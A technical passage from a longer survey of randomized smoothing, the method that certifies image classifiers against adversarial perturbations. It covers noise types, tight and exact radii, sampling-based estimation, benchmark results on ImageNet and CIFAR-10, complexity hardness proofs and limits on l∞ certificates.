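Let p be the probability that f labels a noisy copy of x "cat", and suppose an attacker moves the input to x′. Lee and colleagues consider every classifier with the same p at x and look for the one least likely to label a noisy copy of x′ "cat". If even that classifier does so with probability above 1/2, then f does too, and g still returns "cat" at x′.

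Finding the worst classifier is a budgeting problem. Every possible noisy image has one probability under the noise around x and another under the noise around x′. The classifier must label enough images "cat" to reach a total of p around x, and the worst one does so while adding as little as possible around x′. Suppose the images fall into three regions:

| Region | Probability around x | Probability around x′ | Ratio |
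|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The ratio in the last column is the likelihood ratio. The worst classifier labels regions "cat" in order of this ratio, highest first, until their total probability around x reaches p. For p = 0.9, it labels all of regions 1 and 2 and half of region 3 "cat". Its probability of "cat" around x′ is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, so g keeps its label at x′. For p = 0.8, it labels only regions 1 and 2 "cat", the total around x′ is 0.4, and there is no certificate. The total around x′ reaches the threshold of 0.5 at p ≈ 0.833.

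No other order gives a lower total around x′. For example, moving 0.05 of the budget from region 1 to region 3 leaves the total around x unchanged, but it removes 0.01 around x′ and adds 0.15, a net increase of 0.14. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests. A statistician faces the same problem when deciding from one noisy image whether the noise was centred on x or x′.

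Certifying a whole ball requires repeating the argument for the worst x′ in it. For common kinds of noise, symmetry makes that point easy to find.

### Uniform noise

In the simplest case, smoothing adds an independent random number between −γ and γ to each of the d coordinates. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2γ, and those of x′ fill a shifted cube of the same size. Let v be the fraction of the first cube that lies outside the second.

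The likelihood ratio is infinite at points only in the first cube, 1 in the overlap, and 0 at points only in the second. In the worst classifier, v of the label's probability p around x therefore comes from points only in the first cube, which add nothing to its probability around x′. The remaining p − v comes from the overlap, which adds exactly p − v around x′. The label is safe if p − v is above 1/2.

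Under the l1 norm, the attacker has a total change of r to divide among the coordinates. A shift of a in one coordinate leaves a fraction 1 − a/2γ of the cube in the overlap, and the fractions for different coordinates multiply. Since (1 − s)(1 − t) is never less than 1 − s − t, the attacker shrinks the overlap most by putting the whole change into one coordinate. Then v = r/2γ, and the condition p − r/2γ > 1/2 gives the certified l1 radius

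r = γ(2p − 1).

With γ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8.

Under l∞, every coordinate can shift by r at once, so the overlap is (1 − r/2γ)ᵈ and the radius is 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)). For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and the same γ and p, the radius is about 0.0003 on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than a tenth of a brightness level.

The l1 radius can't exceed γ even when p = 1, because f might return "cat" only inside the cube. Lee and colleagues call the radius "inadequate" for this reason and treat the uniform case as a warm-up. Later work rates uniform noise more favorably. The main alternative for l1 is Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the Laplace radius as −λ log(2(1 − p)), where λ is the scale of the noise. This radius has no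 upper limit, but at equal standard deviation uniform noise certifies a larger one until p reaches about 0.94. In CIFAR-10 results collected in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), networks trained and smoothed with uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 59.4% at l1 radius 1 and 29.2% at radius 3, compared with 38.8% and 7.1% for the best Laplace results.

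### Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If the attacker moves x by δ, the likelihood ratio at a noisy image z is

exp((||δ||² − 2δ·(z − x)) / 2σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attacker's move, δ. Labelling points "cat" in order of the ratio therefore fills one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst classifier is linear.

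Write Φ(t) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The boundary has to lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so that a fraction p of the noise falls on the near side. When the attacker moves the input by r towards the boundary, the probability of "cat" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For any p above 1/2, this is the certified l2 radius.

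Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires Φ⁻¹(p) to be at least 2, so p must be at least 0.977. The base classifier therefore has to give the same label to at least about 977 of every 1,000 noisy copies of the input.

| p | Radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.977 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

When σ doubles to 0.5, the p needed for a radius of 0.5 falls to 0.841. But noisier images are harder to classify, so the actual p usually falls too.

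The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an l2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5. The proof depends on the noise along the direction of the attacker's perturbation, which has a standard deviation of only 0.25.

The formula doesn't contain the number of pixels, but the certified radius can still grow with image size because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has twice the width and height, f can first average each two-by-two block of pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so σ can double with no loss of accuracy, and the certified radius doubles too. A perturbation of the same strength per pixel also has twice the l2 length in the larger image, so the guarantee covers the same strength per pixel at both sizes.

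An l∞ ball fits inside an l2 ball only if its radius is smaller by a factor of at least √d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. The l∞ radius that an l2 certificate guarantees therefore shrinks as images get larger. On ImageNet, an l2 radius of 0.5 certifies an l∞ radius of about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

The noise level can differ between pixels. Hong and colleagues divide each coordinate by its own noise level, which reduces the problem to the standard one. If p is 0.977 and two pixels have noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, the certified region extends 0.5 along the first pixel's axis and 1.0 along the second's. The size of the largest l2 ball inside the region depends on the smallest noise level.

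With more than two classes, "cat" can win with less than half the votes. If p_A is the probability of the top label and p_B that of the runner-up, Cohen and colleagues prove the more general radius

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, this is 0.55σ, compared with 0.25σ from p_A alone.

Two later papers, which Cohen and colleagues cite in a footnote, derived the same guarantee by showing that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. Smoothing any base classifier therefore gives a useful Lipschitz bound, which is hard to obtain for an ordinary ReLU network.

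### Earlier, looser guarantees

People had tried adding noise as a heuristic defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first one with a tool from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a program. They treated pixels like people's records. Gaussian noise guarantees an inequality of the form

P(f gives "cat" around x) ≤ e^β · P(f gives "cat" around x′) + γ,

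where β and γ are small numbers that depend on σ and the distance moved (this γ is unrelated to the width of the uniform noise). If p is large enough, the inequality forces "cat" to stay ahead at x′. Lécuyer and colleagues used this to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier.

Li and colleagues improved the bound with Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Applying f to the two distributions of noisy inputs can't make the resulting label distributions differ more than the input distributions do. The divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, which can be used to calculate a limit on how far the label probabilities can shift.

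The methods of Lécuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues lose information because they summarise the two noise distributions in one or two numbers. Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson argument, which loses none because it uses the likelihood ratio at every point. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the certified radius is 0.13 for Lécuyer and colleagues, 0.41 for Li and colleagues, and 0.50 for Cohen and colleagues. All three radii are for the same smoothed classifier, so the better proofs increase the radius that can be certified without changing how robust the classifier is.

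### Estimating p by sampling

For a neural network nobody knows how to compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and choose the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of samples.
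4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 98,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is about 0.9786, and the certified radius is 0.506. Using the raw proportion of 0.98 would give a radius of 0.513, but the true p might be lower than 0.98.

The second step needs fresh samples because reusing the first ones would tend to overestimate the probability of the label that came out on top. If the first step picks the wrong label, that label's true probability is usually below 1/2, and the procedure will almost certainly abstain. The procedure also doesn't estimate the runner-up's probability separately, but assigns it all the probability that remains. Cohen and colleagues found this assumption roughly true in practice.

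The certificate is guaranteed to hold only if the lower bound on p is correct. With probability at most 0.1%, the samples are so unrepresentative that this bound exceeds the true p, and the certified radius may then be too large. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. Lowering the rate takes more samples, and the method is already slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images needs more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

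False certificates have little effect on certified accuracy averaged over many images. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for possible false certificates, and it lowers a measured certified accuracy of 49% on 500 test images to about 48%.

Returning a label takes fewer samples than certifying one. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, gave the right label for 65% of images and abstained on 12% because the top two labels were too close to separate. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation inside the certified ball. The perturbation can't make another label more probable than "cat", but it can lower p to just above 1/2, where a small sample is no longer enough to tell which label is more probable. The certificate rules out any label other than "cat" at that input, up to the permitted error rate, but the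 classifier may still abstain.

### Tight and exact

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than the radius, there is a base classifier with the same label probabilities at x whose smoothed version changes its label under that perturbation. So no one can certify a larger region containing the ball of that radius from those probabilities alone.

An exact certificate would give the true radius for the particular f in use. For a linear f with two classes, the tight radius is also exact, because f is the worst case. The linear classifier from the first section has an exact radius of 1.6 at (3, 1). With σ = 1, the probability p is Φ(1.6), or 0.945, and the formula gives 1.6. With σ = 0.5, p rises to 0.9993 and the formula still gives 1.6.

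Now suppose a classifier takes a single number and returns "cat" from −2σ to 2σ and "dog" everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input stays inside the interval with probability 0.9545, so the certified radius is 1.69σ. The true radius is about 2.00σ, because when the input reaches 2σ, half the noisy inputs fall beyond the right end and only a tiny fraction beyond the left, which brings the probability of "cat" down to about 1/2. At the certified radius, "cat" still has a probability of 0.62.

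The gap arises because f's errors, the 4.55% of noisy inputs labelled "dog", are split equally between left and right. An attacker who moves right gets closer only to the errors on the right. The worst classifier with the same p has all its errors on that side, and counting labels can't distinguish it from f.

The gap between the certified radius and the true one can also be infinite. Let σ = 1, and let f return "dog" between −0.66 and 0.66 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 49% of the noise lands in the "dog" interval, and at every other input the share is smaller. The smoothed classifier g therefore returns "cat" everywhere, and no perturbation can change its label. But p at 0 is 0.51, which certifies a radius of about 0.025. Cohen and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for any certified radius. The two classifiers also disagree at 0, where f returns "dog".

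Real networks probably fall in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD that averages gradients over 1,000 noise samples per step. Among images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%. So for about half the images, the true radius is at most twice the certified radius. For the others, the true radius is unknown because the attack failed to find an adversarial example within 2R, which doesn't prove that none exists.

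### Changing a few pixels

The Neyman–Pearson argument also works for discrete inputs under the l0 norm, where the attacker may change up to r coordinates. Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each coordinate with probability α and otherwise replaces it with another value chosen at random.

Suppose each pixel of a black-and-white image keeps its value with probability α = 0.8, and an attacker flips one pixel. Only that pixel affects the likelihood ratio between the original and altered images. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for noisy images that show the pixel's original value and 1/4 for those that show the flipped value. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the predicted class under noise around the original image. The worst-case classifier first assigns that class to the noisy images with ratio 4, which have probability 0.8 around the original image and 0.2 around the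 altered one. The remaining p − 0.8 comes from images with ratio 1/4, which are four times as likely around the altered image. The class therefore has probability 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8) around the altered image, which exceeds 1/2 when p exceeds 0.875.

For r changed pixels, the ratio depends only on how many coordinates of the noisy image differ from each of the two images. This gives at most (d + 1)² regions, however many images there are, and a formula counts the images in each. By symmetry, the threshold on p is the same for every image and every choice of r pixels, so it has to be computed only once for each r and α. For ImageNet, each computation took about four days. The probabilities were too small for floating-point arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues used large integers.

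They compared this certificate with the Gaussian one on black-and-white MNIST digits. Changing r pixels of such an image moves it by √r in l2 distance, so the Gaussian formula applies too. Adding Gaussian noise and then rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 produces exactly the discrete noise, which makes it possible to run both certificates on the same smoothed network:

| Pixels changed | p needed, discrete | p needed, Gaussian | Certified accuracy, discrete | Certified accuracy, Gaussian | Exhaustive search |
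|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.954 | 92.1% | 83.0% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.991 | 77.4% | 55.7% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 53.9% | 27.2% | not run |

Both certificates are tight, but for different sets of classifiers. The Gaussian certificate allows for a base classifier that takes the unrounded noise as input, which this network never receives. Excluding such classifiers makes the worst case less severe and the certified radius larger.

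The last column comes from trying every possible change, which is feasible for one or two pixels. The discrete certificate gives an accuracy about 3 percentage points below the true robust accuracy for one changed pixel and 15 points below it for two. This is rare direct evidence of how far a tight certificate can fall short of an exact one on a trained network.

On ImageNet, the discrete certificate guaranteed 53.8% accuracy against a change to one colour value, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. When seven colour values could change, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%. The best network for one change used α = 0.4, so the noise replaced 60% of colour values. The smoothed classifier still labelled 65.0% of unaltered images correctly.

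### Decision trees, where p is computable

Knowing more about f should close the gap, and decision trees are one example. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. Lee and colleagues consider trees on binary inputs that use each feature at most once. The noise then affects each answer independently, so one pass from the leaves to the root computes p exactly, without sampling.

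The exact worst case is also easy to find. Changing a feature affects only the node that tests it, so changes in the left half of the tree don't affect the right half. Dynamic programming starts at the bottom of the tree, solves small subproblems, and combines their answers to find the worst way to split r changes between the two halves. This gives an exact certificate for the smoothed tree.

Consider a tree with five levels of questions. The answers to the first four only determine which of 16 features the last question reads, and the tree outputs 1 if that feature is 1. Let all 16 of these features be 1 in the input, and let α = 0.8. Whichever feature the tree reads, the noise has kept it with probability 0.8, so p = 0.8. The attacker's best single change is to the feature that the tree would read without noise. The noisy input reaches that feature with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so p falls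 to

0.59 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55,

and the label survives. The certificate based on p alone requires 0.875 and has to decline. It must allow for a tree that always reads the same feature, and such a tree would have p = 0.2 after the change.

Lee and colleagues tested smoothed trees on molecules described by 1,024 binary features, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. Changing one feature was always enough to push an ordinary tree's predicted probability to the wrong extreme, while the smoothed trees were consistently more robust. On average, the exact worst-case probability differed from the bound based on p alone by 0.358 when the attacker could change one feature and by 0.402 when the attacker could change two.

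Using each feature only once is a severe restriction, and single trees are weak image classifiers. For neural networks, nobody has a comparable way to compute p or the true worst case.

### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

A smoothed classifier's accuracy depends on how well its base classifier f handles noisy images. Networks trained on clean photographs classify such images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with added noise. They got the best results when they used the same σ in training and certification.

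In 2019, a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at l2 radius 0.5, and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At the time, no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, where other certified defences also worked, smoothing beat a leading method for training verifiable networks at all but the smallest radii. Both used the same small network architecture, and smoothing probably did better because the other method had driven many of its network's weights to zero.

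Most later progress has come from improving the base classifier f while keeping the same formula for the radius. Denoised smoothing builds f from a denoiser, which removes the noise from the image, and an ordinary classifier, which labels the result. Diffusion models are very good denoisers. Better attacks kept lowering the robustness estimates for diffusion purification. But when a smoothed classifier uses the same kind of model, no attack can overturn its guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how f works.

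*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several such systems on ImageNet, all using 10,000 noise samples per image and an error probability of 0.1%. The fixed-noise system consists of two off-the-shelf models, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and the classifier BEiT with 305 million. The table shows certified accuracy. The two fixed-noise columns use the best noise level for each radius.

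| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, fixed noise | Multiscale | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (σ = 0.25) | 64.4% (σ = 0.5) | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% (σ = 0.5) | 52.4% (σ = 0.5) | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 29% (σ = 0.5) | 34.8% (σ = 0.5) | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% (σ = 1.0) | 24.0% (σ = 1.0) | 25.2% | 17.0% |

At radius 0.5, certified accuracy has risen from 49% to 64.4%, even though the newer test used a tenth as many samples. The comparison leaves out σ = 0.25 for the diffusion system. Lower noise usually helps at small radii, so this system may be able to certify more than 64.4% at this radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also found diffusion-based methods ahead on ImageNet. Its own method beat the other systems in its comparison and ran 9 to 12 times faster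 than the diffusion pipelines.

The last two columns come from systems that choose the noise level σ separately for each image. A fixed σ limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower bound on p is 0.9993 and the certified radius is 3.2σ, so σ = 0.5 can never certify radius 2.0. A larger σ raises this limit but lowers accuracy at small radii. With σ = 1.0, the diffusion system certifies only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

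If σ depends on the input, an attacker might move the input to a point where the system uses different noise. This would break the proof, which compares two noise distributions with the same σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. They train a second network to choose σ, smooth that network too, and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up.

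On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ. Sun and colleagues' system did better than Multiscale, the leading earlier method of this kind, at three of the four ImageNet radii in the table, but at each of the four, some fixed noise level did better than their system. Its advantage is that a single system gives useful certificates at both small and large radii, which helps users who don't know in advance which radius they will need.

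On ImageNet, too, smoothing still certifies far more images than deterministic methods do. At l2 radius 1, the diffusion system certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificates involve no sampling error.

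## What remains intractable for the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate depends on p, the probability that the base classifier f gives the top label to a noisy copy of the input. According to Cohen and colleagues, the method's "one major drawback" is that p cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Estimating p by sampling is good enough for most purposes. In the worst case, though, exact questions about the smoothed classifier g are at least as hard as exact questions about f. Even finding g's label at a single input can be intractable, whereas finding f's label takes one run of the network.

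### Counting instead of searching

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems. For example, deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is an NP problem, and counting its satisfying assignments is the corresponding #P problem. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause in the formula has two literals, a fast algorithm can tell whether a satisfying assignment exists, but counting the assignments is #P-complete.

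*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) turns network verification into the problem of counting the inputs in a finite grid for which a network violates a safety property. In its small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points are violations, so a uniformly random grid point is a violation with probability 87.7%. If a violation means any label other than "cat", this is the probability that f does not return "cat" under uniform noise on the grid.

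Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. Their proof uses the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues, in which satisfying assignments correspond to counterexamples. The original reduction also accepts fractional inputs, which would inflate the count on a grid that includes them. Sälzer and Lange's corrected gadget makes the correspondence one-to-one. The reduction to narrow networks by Bournez and colleagues also preserves the count, because the number of valid codes at which the network outputs zero equals the number of satisfying assignments.

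### Majorities

With two classes, g's label depends only on whether p exceeds 1/2. Questions of this kind belong to PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of the possible random choices lead to "yes". PP contains NP, and a machine that answered PP questions instantly could compute any #P count in polynomial time.

In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied the threshold question for uniform noise. They call a ball ε-robust if the network correctly labels more than a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs in it, and they proved that deciding whether a ball is ε-robust is PP-complete when the inputs come from a finite set. To prove hardness, they reduce from the problem of deciding whether at least half of a Boolean formula's assignments satisfy it.

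The difficulty of the majority question depends on clause length. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) gives a linear-time algorithm for formulas whose clauses have at most three literals. Part of the reason this is possible is that a random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8. If a formula has six such clauses with no variables in common, a random assignment satisfies all six with probability (7/8)⁶, or about 0.45, so the answer is "no". Formulas without six such clauses have a special structure that the algorithm uses. For general formulas, the problem is PP-complete, even when the formula consists of four-literal clauses and a single long clause.

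Bournez and colleagues derive the hardness of a majority question about narrow networks from majority-3SAT, which they describe as PP-complete. But majority-3SAT can be solved in polynomial time, so that step fails unless PP equals P. Their counting result still holds, and Huang and colleagues' proof isn't affected because it uses general formulas.

### Gaussian noise

No published hardness proof seems to cover class probabilities under Gaussian noise. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) proves a counting-type hardness result with Gaussian inputs, but for assembling a network from a given collection of weights. The argument below is this report's own, though its main trick, turning Gaussian coordinates into discrete ones, also appears in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022).

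Take a formula with n variables and m clauses. Let the input be the origin, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each of n coordinates. Every coordinate is equally likely to end up positive or negative, so all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely. Let positive stand for true. A network can read the sign of a noisy coordinate z with a steep clamp,

c(z) = max(0, 4ⁿz) − max(0, 4ⁿz − 1),

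which is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is above 4⁻ⁿ. More ReLU units then compute a value for each clause, as in the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues. If the clause values add up to S, then max(0, S − (m − 1)) is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Let f return "cat" when this output is above 1/2.

The network computes every sign correctly unless some coordinate lands between 0 and 4⁻ⁿ. The Gaussian density is always below 0.4, so this happens with probability at most 0.4n/4ⁿ, and p differs from the fraction of satisfying assignments by at most that much. Multiplying p by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments with an error of at most 0.2, so rounding gives the exact number. The weight 4ⁿ takes 2n + 1 binary digits to write, so the network is small enough for a reduction. Computing p exactly, or even to n + 2 binary digits, is therefore #P-hard.

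For example, the formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄) is true for 12 of its 16 assignments, so the network's p is within 0.007 of 0.75. The certified l2 radius is about 0.67.

Deciding whether p exceeds 1/2 takes one more step. If exactly half of the assignments satisfied the formula, the small error could tip the answer either way. Two new variables, Y and Z, prevent such ties:

- Add the literal ¬Y to every clause of the original formula.
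- Add the clauses (Y ∨ Z) and (Y ∨ ¬X₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Xₙ).

If s assignments satisfy the original formula, the new formula has 2s satisfying assignments with Y true and 2ⁿ − 1 with Y false. The total is odd, so it can't be exactly half of the 2ⁿ⁺² assignments. It is more than half if and only if s is more than half of 2ⁿ. Finding g's label is therefore PP-hard.

### The true radius of a smoothed classifier

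An exact certificate for g also has to account for everywhere an attacker could move the input. This is hard too, by a similar argument that is again this reference's own. Take a 3-SAT formula F, and let f return "dog" when F ∧ Y₁ ∧ Y₂ is true according to the clamps, and "cat" otherwise. At the origin, Y₁ and Y₂ are both true only a quarter of the time, so g returns "cat".

If F is satisfiable, an attacker can move every coordinate by 3 towards a satisfying assignment. Each coordinate's noisy sign then matches the assignment with probability 0.99865. With 100 variables, all the signs match with probability about 0.87, so g returns "dog". If F is unsatisfiable, f returns "dog" only when some coordinate lands on the slope of a clamp. That almost never happens, no matter where the attacker moves the input, so g always returns "cat".

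Deciding whether g has an adversarial example within l∞ distance 3σ of the origin therefore amounts to solving 3-SAT. With more variables, the distance must grow slightly, in proportion to √(ln n). Sampling doesn't help, because an efficient randomized algorithm for this problem would put NP inside BPP. But the argument works only for a large ball. In l2 distance the attacker moves 30σ, far beyond the radii that smoothing certifies in practice, so the question is still open for small l2 balls.

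### Why estimating p is easy

Estimating p to within an error of ε is a much easier problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples are enough for the estimate to be within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 38,000 samples. The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the number of weights.

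Certifying by sampling doesn't contradict the hardness results. To tell whether a formula with 100 variables has exactly 2⁹⁹ satisfying assignments or one more, an estimate of p would need an error below 2⁻¹⁰¹, which takes more than 10⁶¹ samples. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald et al., 2019) makes the same point about related questions. Checking a probability against a threshold is PP-hard, but the problem is in BPP if the probability is guaranteed to be at least some fixed distance from the threshold. In smoothing, the hard inputs are those where the top two labels are almost equally likely, and the procedure can abstain on them.

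Sampling does limit the radius. If all N samples agree, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/N), where α is the permitted error probability. With α = 0.001, the largest possible certificates are:

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

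The gain from each tenfold increase keeps shrinking. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

### Bounds on p without sampling error

Branch and bound can replace the statistical estimate of p with bounds that are certain. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this by splitting on hidden units, as most leading exact verifiers do. Suppose the score is max(0, z) − 1, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and the goal is to bound the probability that the score is positive. Before any split, the triangle relaxation for z between −3 and 3 bounds max(0, z) above by (z + 3)/2. This exceeds 1 when z is above −1, so the upper bound on the probability is about 0.84. After a split on the sign of z, the score is never positive in the negative case and is positive in the other case only when z exceeds 1, so the probability is 0.159.

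Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) split the input region instead. On a set of questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, their tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. But the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and neither method has scaled to anything near the size of the ImageNet classifiers that smoothing can handle. Both methods also have to analyse the network, which smoothing avoids.

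### Cheaper certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the large networks but give up the guarantee for each individual input. They replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold λ. They use a calibration set of typical inputs to choose λ so that, averaged over future inputs, the test accepts an attacker-flipped prediction at most 5% of the time. This guarantee covers attacked inputs as well as clean ones.

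They tested this on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5. Choosing the label takes 50 runs of the network in every case:

| Method | Images certified | Runs for the certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | For each input |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 1 | On average |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | On average |

An average guarantee may suit a service that handles millions of similar requests. It is weaker where particular inputs matter, because all the false approvals could fall in one class. The radius here is also small, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say the low-compute test keeps much of smoothing's performance only at small radii.

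*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the network's runs on noisy inputs with a calculation. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function, works out how Gaussian noise would spread the final scores, and fits a simple probability distribution to the predicted labels. It then samples from that distribution, which takes almost no time. On small devices like the Raspberry Pi, certification was up to 494 times faster.

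The paper describes the resulting guarantee as formal, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's true behaviour under noise. For example, in the two-unit network with score 1 + max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂), both units are inactive at (−1, −1). A linear approximation there predicts that noise has no effect on the score, but noise with σ = 1 changes the label about 6% of the time. Without a proven limit on the approximation error, the method estimates the certified radius but does not certify robustness.

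Discarding some of the noisy samples can cause a similar mistake. Some systems discard those on which the network has low confidence and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with one input coordinate and σ = 1. Noisy values below −1 count as votes for label 0, values above 1 count as votes for label 1, and the system discards the rest. At −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

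The formula fails because the share of samples that are kept also changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues fix this by counting the discarded samples in the total. Label 0 then has probability 0.184 and label 1 has 0.136, and the two-class radius formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found cases where a published system's label changed within its incorrectly computed radius.

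### The l∞ barrier

Smoothing certifies an l2 radius, which has to be divided by √d to get an l∞ radius, where d is the number of input values. Taking more samples doesn't remove this factor. On ImageNet, √d is about 388, so certifying the common l∞ radius of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, the noise level σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

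Using a different kind of noise doesn't help much. Suppose f averages all d pixel values and compares the average with a threshold. If the noise is independent across pixels with standard deviation s, the noise in the average has standard deviation only s/√d. An attacker who raises every pixel by r raises the average by r, which flips the smoothed label once r reaches a small multiple of s/√d. Any certificate that uses only p must hold for this classifier too.

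In 2020, three groups proved more general versions of this limit:

- Kumar and colleagues considered a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across pixels. The largest certifiable l∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For an l_q norm with q above 2, the rate is 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q).
- Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. Any noise that certifies l∞ radius r for every base classifier must have a standard deviation at least proportional to r√d on 99% of the pixels, for a given gap between the top two labels.
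- Yang and colleagues considered any certificate that uses only the label probabilities under noise. In high dimensions, such a certificate can't achieve useful accuracy beyond an l∞ radius proportional to 1/√d.

These limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same label probabilities, so proving a larger l∞ radius requires information about f beyond those probabilities.

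### Sampling from a second distribution

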